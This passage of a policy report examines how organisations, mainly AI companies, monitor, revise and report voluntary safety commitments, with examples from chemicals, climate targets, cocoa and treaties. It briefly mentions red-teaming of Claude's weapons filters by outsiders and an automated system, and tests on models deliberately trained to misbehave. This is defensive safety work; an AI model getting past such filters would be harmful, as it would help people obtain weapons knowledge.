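Monitoring can also help people who intend to meet a target, because it shows them when they are falling behind. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 studies with 19,951 participants in total. Each study randomly assigned people to a programme that encouraged them to monitor their progress towards a goal or to a control group.

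The researchers included only studies that measured both how often people monitored themselves and how well they then did. This matters because many programmes combine monitoring with other techniques. One 16-week course on diet and exercise, for example, used activity diaries alongside 14 other methods, so its results alone are weak evidence of the diaries' effect.

The programmes greatly increased monitoring, by 1.98 standard deviations, and improved goal attainment by 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.48). A typical person in the monitoring groups did better than about 66 percent of the control group. The increase in monitoring helped explain the improvement, so the other techniques are less likely to have been responsible for all of it.

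The effect on goal attainment was larger when people physically recorded their progress, and when they reported it or made it public. A small audience counted as public, such as a weight-loss class watching someone step on the scales or researchers receiving step counts. This fits the earlier suggestion that publicity helps when the audience will ask about progress later. But the comparison is between studies, and those with public reporting may have differed in other ways.

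Monitoring does not always help. In one trial, patients with heart failure who learned to weigh themselves daily had no better quality of life after a year than patients who received the usual care. In another, people who carried an ultraviolet light meter spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn than people without one. Perhaps the meter made them feel safe. An AI company could make the same mistake if a test puts its model just below a danger threshold and it treats the result as permission to relax.

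These experiments are better evidence about sincere organisations than about insincere ones. Somebody who wants to lose weight benefits from seeing the number on the scales, but a company that has decided not to pay for a safeguard already knows it is missing. Monitoring changes that company's decision only if somebody else gets the information.

### Self-monitoring in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer parallel to AI companies' voluntary commitments. Chemical trade associations created it after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In the United States, the industry's main association required its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, and at first they assessed their own progress.

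King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that American factories had to report by law. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster; if anything, members improved more slowly. They argue that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, because the association neither verified their performance nor punished laggards.

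The companies that joined differed from those that stayed out, so the comparison can't rule out that members would have done even worse without joining. But it is evidence against treating membership as a sign of improvement. Researchers could make the comparison only because the government required every factory, member or not, to publish data on its releases. No comparable public data exist on how well AI companies protect their models from theft.

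Darnall and Sides (2008), in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, pooled earlier studies of several such schemes. Companies in schemes that relied on self-monitoring improved their environmental performance less than companies that had not joined. One possible reason is that self-monitored schemes attract companies that want the reputation more than the improvement, as in the model when *A* is large and *p* is small.

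The American association later required its members to get certificates from outside auditors. The auditors certify a management system, checking that a company has procedures for controlling pollution and follows them. A company can pass and still release a great deal of pollution. Similarly, Harkin and colleagues say that a person who tracks one behaviour, such as snacking, may learn little about a result that depends on many, such as weight. AI auditors will face the same choice between checking whether a company followed its testing procedure and checking whether its model is dangerous.

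### Scoring sixteen companies from public documents

Nobody officially collected results for the White House commitments of 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used what the companies had published to score all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the promise about research on societal risks became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then searched each company's blog posts, technical papers, policies and other documents for evidence published by the end of 2024, partly using an AI search tool. They ignored leaks, news stories and outside analysis so that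 each company's score depended only on what it had chosen to disclose.

Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and had to support every score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. This is further evidence that vague promises are hard to check, even for people who have the documents.

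OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent. The other companies scored between 37 and 53 percent, except Apple, which scored 13 percent but had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues report an average of 52 percent in the journal abstract, which matches the individual scores, but 53.3 percent in the body of the paper.

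The six leaders were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, and the others about 40 percent. The forum's technical guidance could have helped them, but they were also the largest developers, with more staff to write documents and more public attention. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged less than 45 percent. Since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, the researchers suspect that the first group's business was already closer to what the commitments asked for.

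The worst result was for protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. The commitment has three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Eleven companies scored zero on all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored two out of three, and no company scored three. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that would take 11 points in total, and five companies with at most two points each can't have earned more than ten.)

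Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92 percent. That average is somewhat inflated, because half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound and the researchers gave them the points anyway. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 percent.

### What a zero means

A company could get a zero for a promise it had kept, because a zero meant only that the researchers had not found enough public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their models, so a company could have kept most of the others without publishing evidence that it had. Publishing some kinds of evidence, such as the details of a security system, might also help a thief.

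A zero is stronger evidence that a company didn't keep a promise if keeping it would normally leave a public trace. The number of companies that earned a point varied widely between indicators.

| What the company promised | Companies with the point (of 16) | Public trace if kept |
|---|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 | Yes, the promise is to publish |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Usually |
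| Share information with other companies | 9 | Often not |
| Share information with the government | 2 | Often not |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Often not |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 | Usually |

Suppose half of all companies keep a given promise, and a company scores zero if there is no public evidence that it did. If the promise is to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, perhaps 95 percent of the companies that keep it will leave public evidence, because a reward that nobody hears about attracts no reports. A company that scores zero then has only about a 5 percent chance of having kept the promise (0.025 / 0.525). If the promise is to watch for insider threats, perhaps 30 percent of the companies that keep it will say so in public, and a company that scores zero has a 41 percent chance of having kept it (0.35 / 0.85).

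The numbers in this example are invented, but they show why the study's low score of 34 percent for outside reporting of flaws is stronger evidence of broken promises than its even lower score for model weights. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, which Wang and colleagues found especially surprising because companies have good reason to advertise such rewards.

Scores like these also give companies more reason to do visible work, and to publish more about work they already do. With the same numbers, starting to pay for reports of flaws reduces a company's chance of a zero by 95 percentage points, while starting an insider-threat programme reduces it by only 30 points, although that work may be harder and more important.

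A point doesn't prove success either, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a government-backed consortium, whether or not they shared anything useful there.

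The scores also don't measure whether companies did more than they would have done without the commitments. The researchers searched for actions from the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies also do this to advertise their models. To separate new actions from existing practices, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, for example six months after making a commitment, on what they did about each part of it.

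Another way to check is to ask the companies. A year after the first signatures, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found more evidence of work on testing and watermarking than of sharing information or letting outsiders report problems. Wang and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions, but both methods relied on what companies chose to disclose, so the similar results do not show that the companies' accounts were accurate.

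### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their overall safety practices rather than on one set of promises. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, it gathered evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. It drew on public documents and benchmark results, and sent the companies a survey about matters that are hard to see from outside, such as whistleblower protections and external testing of models.

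Seven experts in AI and its governance then gave each company a grade from A to F in each area. They judged companies against absolute standards, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six areas, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The industry did worst on existential safety, which concerns plans to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity. No company got better than a C- in this area, and most got a D or worse.

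The panel's finding on pause commitments is the most relevant to broken promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Outsiders can check this kind of finding well because they can compare the old and new versions of a published policy without knowing whether any model reached a limit. The index's evidence predates Anthropic's decision in November to pause general releases.

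A company's overall grade doesn't reliably show whether it kept a particular promise. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still hadn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but it avoided a failing grade, largely because of the rules it faces in China. xAI had published a framework but received a failing grade. Both grades could be fair, since the index measures more than frameworks.

The grades also depend on who sits on the panel. Its members include university researchers and the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation. That doesn't make their judgement wrong, but because the individual grades are secret, readers can't tell whether the members largely agreed or were widely split. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, released a justification and a source for each of their 480 scores, so critics can dispute the scores one at a time.

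Employees can sometimes supply evidence that outside scorers lack. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Such an agreement lowers *p* by discouraging the people who can best see the evidence from speaking, as did OpenAI's earlier threat to take back departing employees' equity.

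### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's regular risk reports give outsiders more to examine than most self-reporting does, because the company has to publish its argument for why the risks from its models are acceptable. At least 200 employees can read the full text, so they could also notice if the public version were misleading.

Anthropic needs an outside review only when it significantly redacts a report on a highly capable model or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Using redaction as the trigger makes some sense, because anyone can criticise an argument published in full, so an appointed reviewer seems less necessary. But readers of an unredacted report still can't rerun the tests or see results that the company left out. The rule is also stricter on a detailed report with long redactions than on a vague one that had nothing to redact.

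Outside review has already produced a useful disagreement. METR thought it plausible that models from July had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, whereas Anthropic based its November announcement on models it expected to build. Without METR's published opinion, the public would have had only Anthropic's own judgement, which could require the company to delay a model.

This is better than self-reporting alone, but Anthropic usually decides whether a review has to happen. A fixed schedule, such as a review of every second report, would take that decision away from Anthropic and let the reviewer build a record of comparisons over time.

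### The auditors in the White House accord

The accord of September 2026 goes further on paper, because every signatory is supposed to have an outside auditor. The auditor assesses the same controls as the company's internal team, including those against cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Mascellino writes that both then report to the committee of independent board members, which has to make sure the company deals with the problems they find.

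On 3 December, the White House published the first deadlines it had agreed with the six companies, which include SpaceX, now the owner of xAI. The commitments and dates in the table come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The last column is an assessment of what the public could verify.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
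|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company has announced one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's identity, if the company reveals it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
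| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the committee of independent board members meet and check compliance | Whether the company says the meeting took place |

The first four are much firmer than most AI promises, since each has a named group of companies, an action and a date. A company can meet the fifth without holding a meeting, because it only has to "aim" to hold one.

A company must hire its auditor by the end of December, but Stan found that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The hiring deadline falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have little to audit against. This could help if the auditor criticises weak standards before the company adopts them, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work.

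Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped to design its safeguards and limit the audit to a few of them. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on those few for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but readers can judge her examples without trusting her motives.

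The companies also choose their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from an AI company and expects to keep the contract for another five years unless it writes a harsh report. A harsh report then puts $25 million at risk. If the firm softens the report and people find out, it loses $100 million of business from other clients, so softening is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. Like a company deciding whether to keep a costly promise, the auditor will decide based on whether anyone else can check.

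Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, and their reports are still worth having. Desai attributes this to decades of standards on competence, independence and quality control. She wants AI auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, explain their methods, state what they left out, and have their own work independently reviewed. Independent review would raise the chance of exposure in the example above. She also notes that no single profession has all the necessary skills. Technical evaluators understand how a model might behave or how someone might attack it, while traditional auditors are better at examining a company's controls and records.

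The companies could write such standards themselves, since they agreed in the accord to meet regularly to develop them. A more independent arrangement would have the government assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all six companies pay into. An auditor could then report bad news without losing a client. The companies might object to giving strangers access to their most valuable secrets, but any auditor would need much of that access to check the controls.

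The Trump administration has shown little enthusiasm for that kind of role. Duball reported that, at the signing, the president praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The government's AI task force, which agreed the December deadlines with the companies, told AI developers in October to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Unlike the AI summits, the accord therefore has an official body that could follow up on it, if the task force asks for the results.

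The largest gap is the lack of an explicit commitment to publish the auditor's findings. They go to a committee of the company's own board, and of the five dated commitments, only the one on the roadmap explicitly includes an announcement. A company could hire an auditor in December, receive a damning report in May and keep it private without breaking any of the five commitments. This would correspond to the auditor in the first table with good access and a *p* of 8 percent. The companies could close much of the gap without revealing secrets by publishing the auditor's name, what it did and didn't examine, and whether it found that the controls were working.

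## How targets are revised, replaced or dropped

An auditor can compare a company's results only with the target in force at the time, so a company that expects to miss its target can avoid reporting a miss by changing the target first. But some revisions are sensible, because organisations set targets years ahead based on guesses, and new information can show that a target was a mistake.

### Six ways to change a target

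The cement company promised to cut its kilns' yearly emissions by 30 percent between 2020 and 2030. It could weaken that promise in at least six ways without declaring a miss. The real cases in the table come from *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* by Tatlow (2026), the data lead of the Net Zero Tracker, which records the climate pledges of governments and companies.

| Change | What the cement company could do | Real case | Where the company disclosed it |
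|---|---|---|---|
| Later deadline | Move 2030 to 2035 | UBS moved a target from 2025 to 2035 | Page 44 of a sustainability report |
| Lower number | Promise 20 percent instead of 30 | Shell changed its 2030 target for cutting carbon intensity from 20 percent to 15–20 percent | Small print on page 49 of a sustainability report |
| Narrower scope | Leave out its foreign kilns | Wells Fargo dropped its targets for emissions across its value chain | A dropdown section of a web page |
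| New starting point | Measure from an earlier year with higher emissions | None in Tatlow's review | |
| Replacement | Promise a cut per tonne of cement instead | HSBC replaced a 2030 net zero target for its operations, travel and supply chain with a 40 percent cut, and moved net zero to 2050 | An updated web page |
| Removal | Delete the target | Shell dropped its target of a 45 percent cut in carbon intensity by 2035 | The same report as its other change |

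The banks described these changes in neutral words. UBS said it had "replaced" its target, HSBC that it had "revisited" its own, and Wells Fargo that it had "discontinued" some. Shell printed its old targets for comparison on page 49. Readers had to look closely at the UBS report, or compare it with earlier ones, to spot the change.

A company can also make a weaker target less obvious by stating it as a range. Volvo announced in a press release that it had changed its 2030 target from a 75 percent cut in emissions to a cut of 65–75 percent, which it called an "adjustment". The range still includes the old number, but Volvo can now meet the target with a 65 percent cut. That cut would leave 35 percent of the original emissions instead of 25 percent, or 40 percent more.

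### Evidence that most companies are not retreating

Tatlow chose her cases to illustrate tactics, so they can't show how common these revisions are. Her own organisation, Net Zero Tracker, had earlier argued that the retreat was exaggerated. John Lang, who leads it, reported in *Companies are not ditching net zero* (2024) that the number of companies setting targets had risen by 23 percent in 18 months. He also cited an analysis of more than 70 corporate climate strategies that found no sign of "greenhushing" (keeping quiet about climate goals).

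Lang argued that many companies were withdrawing carbon-neutral claims they had never been able to support. Withdrawing such a claim makes a company's public statements more accurate, so not every withdrawal is a failure.

*What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors* (Climate Action 100+, 2026) found that only "a handful" of American companies had revised or removed emissions targets. But it also found that companies often leave a target out of their latest disclosures without explanation, so a count of known removals is probably too low. Jiang and colleagues studied companies with 2020 targets and found that almost a third had stopped mentioning them. Growth in new targets doesn't show that companies are keeping their old ones, because a company can announce a target for 2040 in the same report that omits its target for 2030.

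The evidence fits a retreat by a minority of companies, whose size nobody knows because the least open companies are the hardest to count.

### Twenty years of promises about child labour in cocoa

In 2001, news reports of child slavery on West African cocoa farms caused an outcry in the United States. Congressman Eliot Engel tried to require labels showing which chocolate was free of child labour, and the industry fought the proposal, according to the Child Labor Coalition, a campaign group. Engel and Senator Tom Harkin instead helped arrange a voluntary agreement, the Harkin–Engel Protocol. Nestlé, Hershey, Mars and other companies pledged to eradicate "the worst forms of child labor", a term that covers slavery and hazardous work, from their West African supplies.

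The companies missed the first deadline and every later one. The German broadcaster DW quotes campaigner Johannes Schorling on the early extensions. ConfectioneryNews' *NORC final report released* (2020) gives the wording of the final target.

| Agreed in | Target | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Eradicate the worst forms of child labour from the companies' West African cocoa | 2005 | Missed, and extended to 2008 |
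| 2005 | The same | 2008 | Missed, and extended to 2010 |
| 2008 | The same | 2010 | Missed, and replaced |
| 2010 | Cut the worst forms by 70 percent "in the aggregate" in the cocoa sectors of Ivory Coast and Ghana | 2020 | Missed |

The 2010 version changed the target's signatories and scope as well as its date and number. The governments of Ivory Coast, Ghana and the United States signed it alongside the industry, and the target covered the cocoa sectors of Ivory Coast and Ghana as a whole. No company had its own share of the 70 percent to deliver. Involving the governments made sense because they had powers that chocolate companies lack, such as building schools and enforcing labour law, but it also meant that each company could share the blame for failure with them.

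In October 2020, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reported that the share of children in farming households in the cocoa areas who did child labour had risen from 31 percent in 2008 to 45 percent in 2019 (Whoriskey, 2020, *Report finds that chocolate industry still relies on more than a million*). A 70 percent cut would have reduced it to about 9 percent. These figures cover all child labour rather than only its worst forms, but the difference is small because nearly all the children were doing hazardous work.

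About 1.56 million children were working in cocoa in the two countries. WBCSD's *Children as young as five still exposed to hazardous work* reports that cocoa production had grown by 62 percent over the period, which may explain part of the increase. Confectionery Production's *NORC study on child labour in Ghana and Ivory Coast cocoa production* stresses the more favourable finding that the rate in cocoa-growing households was stable from 2013 to 2019. The programmes that companies paid for may have stopped the rate from rising further, but a stable rate is still far short of a 70 percent cut.

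The public knows the result because the US Department of Labor, which is outside the industry, paid to measure it. *NORC Final Report* (Kysia, Sadhu and Onyango, 2020), a presentation of the findings, puts the cost at about $3.5 million, all from the department. The department had also signed the 2010 target, so the research it funded showed its own failure as well as the companies'.

In 2001, the companies promised to eradicate all of the worst forms of child labour, with a deadline long before 2020. But Fortune (2020) reported that they had agreed under the 2001 protocol to eradicate 70 percent by 2020, and Confectionery Production also traced the 70 percent goal to 2001. If a replacement target lasts long enough, people may judge the organisation only by the easier target.

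### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

When Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, it also began publishing the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals. Its safety framework describes the goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises that Anthropic will grade its progress openly. The company may change the goals, but says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. Mowshowitz called the new framework "a plan of action, not a set of commitments."

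These goals are a test of whether an organisation will keep a public record of its own targets when nothing obliges it to meet them. Anthropic (2026) logs every change, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording. The table shows the goals as they stood on 19 October 2026. Anthropic alone judged every result.

| Goal | First target date | Changes | Result | Public evidence |
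|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Met, with two projects | Descriptions of both |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Met on 29 March | None, because the report is internal |
| List the components, costs and timelines of a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" | A short summary |
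| Build a prototype that proves which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed at completion | "Broadly achieved" | A short summary |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met on 8 July | The proposals |
| Keep Claude's training in line with its published principles | 1 October 2026 | One rule reworded in July | Retired, with parts unfinished | The principles and reports on models |
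| Find flaws in safeguards better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | None | Met on 6 October | Summary figures |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Not yet due |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Not yet due |
| Complete most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open | Not yet due |
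| Propose how governments can support evaluators inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Added in October | Open | Not yet due |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added in October | Open | Not yet due |

Anthropic closed seven of these twelve goals. It reported meeting four outright and broadly achieving two, and it retired one. It didn't label any of them as missed.

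The clearest success is the goal on red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders to get past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological and chemical weapons. It promised an internal method at least as good as all of those people together, and said in advance that it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. It then tested an automated system against the outsiders on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 contests and tied the other, taking one or two days each time, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

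The result is strong and came almost three months early, but it is narrower than the goal because the comparison covered only filters for biological weapons. Anthropic has promised to publish more detail, which outsiders would need to judge whether the eight questions were a fair sample.

The "broadly achieved" security project is harder to score. By the end of September, Anthropic was supposed to have an inventory of what it would need for a research environment secure enough to resist the world's best-resourced attackers, and a first analysis of costs and timelines. It reported that it had made the inventory and gone further by building prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its work. But it neglected physical security, which was part of the wider project, "in favor of other work". It also published no figures for costs or timelines. The archive lists the project as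 "Completed", which is more confident than Anthropic's own explanation.

Its companion project ended similarly. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights, which would help detect tampering. It then renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it had decided that proof was only one way to get enough assurance. The change may be good engineering, but verification is a less strict goal than proof.

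The retired goal comes closest to an undeclared miss. Anthropic had promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that Claude is safe, partly by testing its methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. It also promised to check samples of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic wrote that it had red-teamed the arguments less extensively than intended. It had stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing its existing reviews had not already caught. That is a good reason to stop the checks, but Anthropic gave no reason for the shortfall in red-teaming. By the definitions in the first section, the company missed part of this target and then dropped it, which readers can tell only because Anthropic described the shortfall.

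Other entries leave smaller gaps. Anthropic declared its policy goal complete a week after the deadline but didn't say when it had finished. After completing the data retention report, it decided against setting a new public goal because "other internal processes" would keep the work moving. Outsiders can't see those processes. Anthropic can meet its January goal on the pace of AI development by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided not to, so it can miss that goal almost only by doing neither.

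Still, the roadmap is a much better record than most companies keep. Anthropic stated how confident it was about many goals, which helps readers avoid giving it too much credit for easy ones. For example, it was "highly confident" about both of the goals due on 1 April. It must also discuss changed and missed goals in its regular risk reports. Eight months is too short to show whether Anthropic will stay this open after an embarrassing failure, and three of the larger goals are due in 2027.

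### How AI companies disclose changes to their frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ends its account of version 2 with a detailed list of twelve changes, but it is easy to miss what some of them mean. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger. In its list, OpenAI explained only that it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because they had played no practical part in its work.

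The practical difference may be smaller than Fortune's account suggests. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on models with their safeguards in place, so the old limit applied to the danger that remained after safeguards. It now considers that method flawed and assesses the safeguards themselves. Even so, a reader of the list would not learn that OpenAI had removed a limit on releases. Four of the twelve entries begin with "clarify", which, like the banks' "revisited", makes a substantive change look like a rewording. One of the four covers OpenAI's new option to lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model.

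OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the "Critical" level of danger. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that a model called Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, it wrote that it "will evolve" the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical, still judging it by the existing framework. Astra therefore reached the threshold before OpenAI made the update it had expected to make, though OpenAI had not promised that update and had added safeguards in the meantime.

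Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, describes its own changes in six points but gives only dates and links for the three earlier versions. To find out what changed in those, a reader has to compare the documents or search for the announcements. The company announced version 3.1 by adding a passage to a blog post it had published seven months earlier (Google DeepMind, 2025), where regular readers could easily overlook it.

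Google DeepMind mostly made its Frontier Safety Framework stricter in version 3.1. It began tracking some risks at a lower level of danger and raised its recommended security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Companies have little reason to hide improvements, so this update is little evidence of how candidly Google DeepMind would report weakening a rule.

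Anthropic goes furthest by publishing "redlines", copies that mark every deleted and added word. But its policy page lists no redline for version 2.0, which widened the exception to its pause commitment, or for version 3.0, which removed the commitment. A redline of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable, but Anthropic could have published a table showing whether it had kept, changed or dropped each old promise.

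### A test for legitimate revision

These cases suggest four conditions for accepting a revision as legitimate.

1. **The organisation announces it before the deadline**, or before the triggering event if the promise has no date. Afterwards, the organisation already knows whether it has missed and can choose new terms to suit the result.
2. **It gives a reason based on new evidence.** If trials show that a new kind of kiln doesn't work, the cement company has learned something about whether its target makes sense. If it is merely behind schedule, it has learned only that it is likely to miss.
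3. **It shows the new text beside the old.** Otherwise people forget the original, as they did with cocoa.
4. **Someone other than the team that would miss the target approves it.** Otherwise the team can move the deadline whenever it falls behind.

The fourth condition is the hardest for an AI company to meet, because the chief executive is responsible for both the promise and the products it would delay. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides on changes to the safety framework after advice from an internal safety group appointed by OpenAI's leaders. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic comes closer to independent approval, because its board must approve changes to its safety framework after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind writes that "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates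 to its framework, but does not name them.

The table shows how the test applies to Anthropic's postponement of its secure-environment study and to OpenAI's 2025 decision to stop tracking persuasion (the risk that AI could manipulate people's beliefs) in its Preparedness Framework.

| Condition | Anthropic's postponement (May 2026) | OpenAI's removal of persuasion (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline or trigger | Yes, ten days before | Yes, by OpenAI's account, since it considered its models safe to release in every area it tracked |
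| New evidence | Partly | No |
| Old text beside the new | Yes, in the archive | Partly: it explains the change but doesn't reprint the old thresholds |
| Independent approval | Not stated | Weak: company leaders decide, though the board can reverse them |

Anthropic's main reason for the delay was that it had moved staff and money to its broader list of security improvements, which it expected to make Claude safer sooner. It also reported that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, which counts as new evidence. The delay looks reasonable, but the broader list isn't due until July 2027, so nobody can yet tell whether moving the resources was worthwhile. The board must approve changes to the safety framework but not to the roadmap, so the team in charge may have moved its own deadline.

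OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for a tracked risk. To qualify, a risk must be able to cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from persuasion is usually more gradual and harder to measure, which is a reason to handle it separately. OpenAI said it would do so through its rules on political use and its investigations of misuse. But it introduced these criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, and it cited no finding that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

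A similar risk returned a year later. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Its contents page lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories.

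## What happens when a target is missed

Most organisations that miss an announced target risk much less than a fine. Jiang and colleagues found no general penalty for missed emissions targets, and the White House accord is only "morally binding". OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its second framework to fit laws that let governments fine it.

In the model, a penalty raises *L*, the loss an organisation suffers if people notice a miss. The company in the earlier example has to spend $40 million to keep its promise. If the chance that people notice a miss is 50 percent, the company will deliver only if *L* is above $80 million. A fine of $1 million would not change its decision, but the company would readily publish a report that costs $100,000 to avoid the same fine.

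### Who can make a miss expensive

Customers rarely switch suppliers over a harm that falls on other people. A bank that uses an AI model for its paperwork has little reason to drop a developer that skipped a test for biological weapons risks. Investors can sell their shares or vote out directors, but a missed safety deadline may raise short-term profits. Staff have more power in AI than in most industries because skilled researchers are scarce, and a few resignations can delay a project.

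Campaigners can single out a company and publicize its conduct to customers, journalists and lawmakers, but they can't take money from it directly. Courts can award damages or order a company to stop, if someone has the right to sue. Regulators can fine a company and demand its documents, so they raise both *p* and *L*.

### Penalties in international treaties

The broadest evidence on penalties comes from treaties. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of the quantitative research on whether treaties achieve their aims. Hoffman said in a Nautilus interview, *Do international treaties work?*, that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis.

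According to the studies summarised in Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. The most harmful results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. In the model, those governments have a high *A* and a low *L*.

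The researchers compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results.

This evidence is suggestive but falls well short of proof. According to the study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the researchers planned to compare treaties by enforcement mechanism before they had results, so they didn't simply pick whichever feature happened to look good. But enforcement isn't assigned to treaties at random. Governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Downs and colleagues also argued that states add enforcement to treaties that demand more, and those treaties may change more because of their demands rather than their enforcement.

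The researchers also converted each result to a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from random variation. An effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 has the same Z-statistic as an effect of 4 with a standard error of 1. The analysis can therefore show that effects are easier to detect in treaties with enforcement, but not how much larger they are.

The timing of the effects also casts some doubt on the enforcement finding. Treaties had their largest effects around signing. Hoffman reports much smaller effects at ratification and none when treaties came into force, which is usually the earliest point at which sanctions can apply. Governments may have changed their behaviour early because they expected sanctions, but the researchers themselves think the social pressure of negotiating and signing caused much of the effect.

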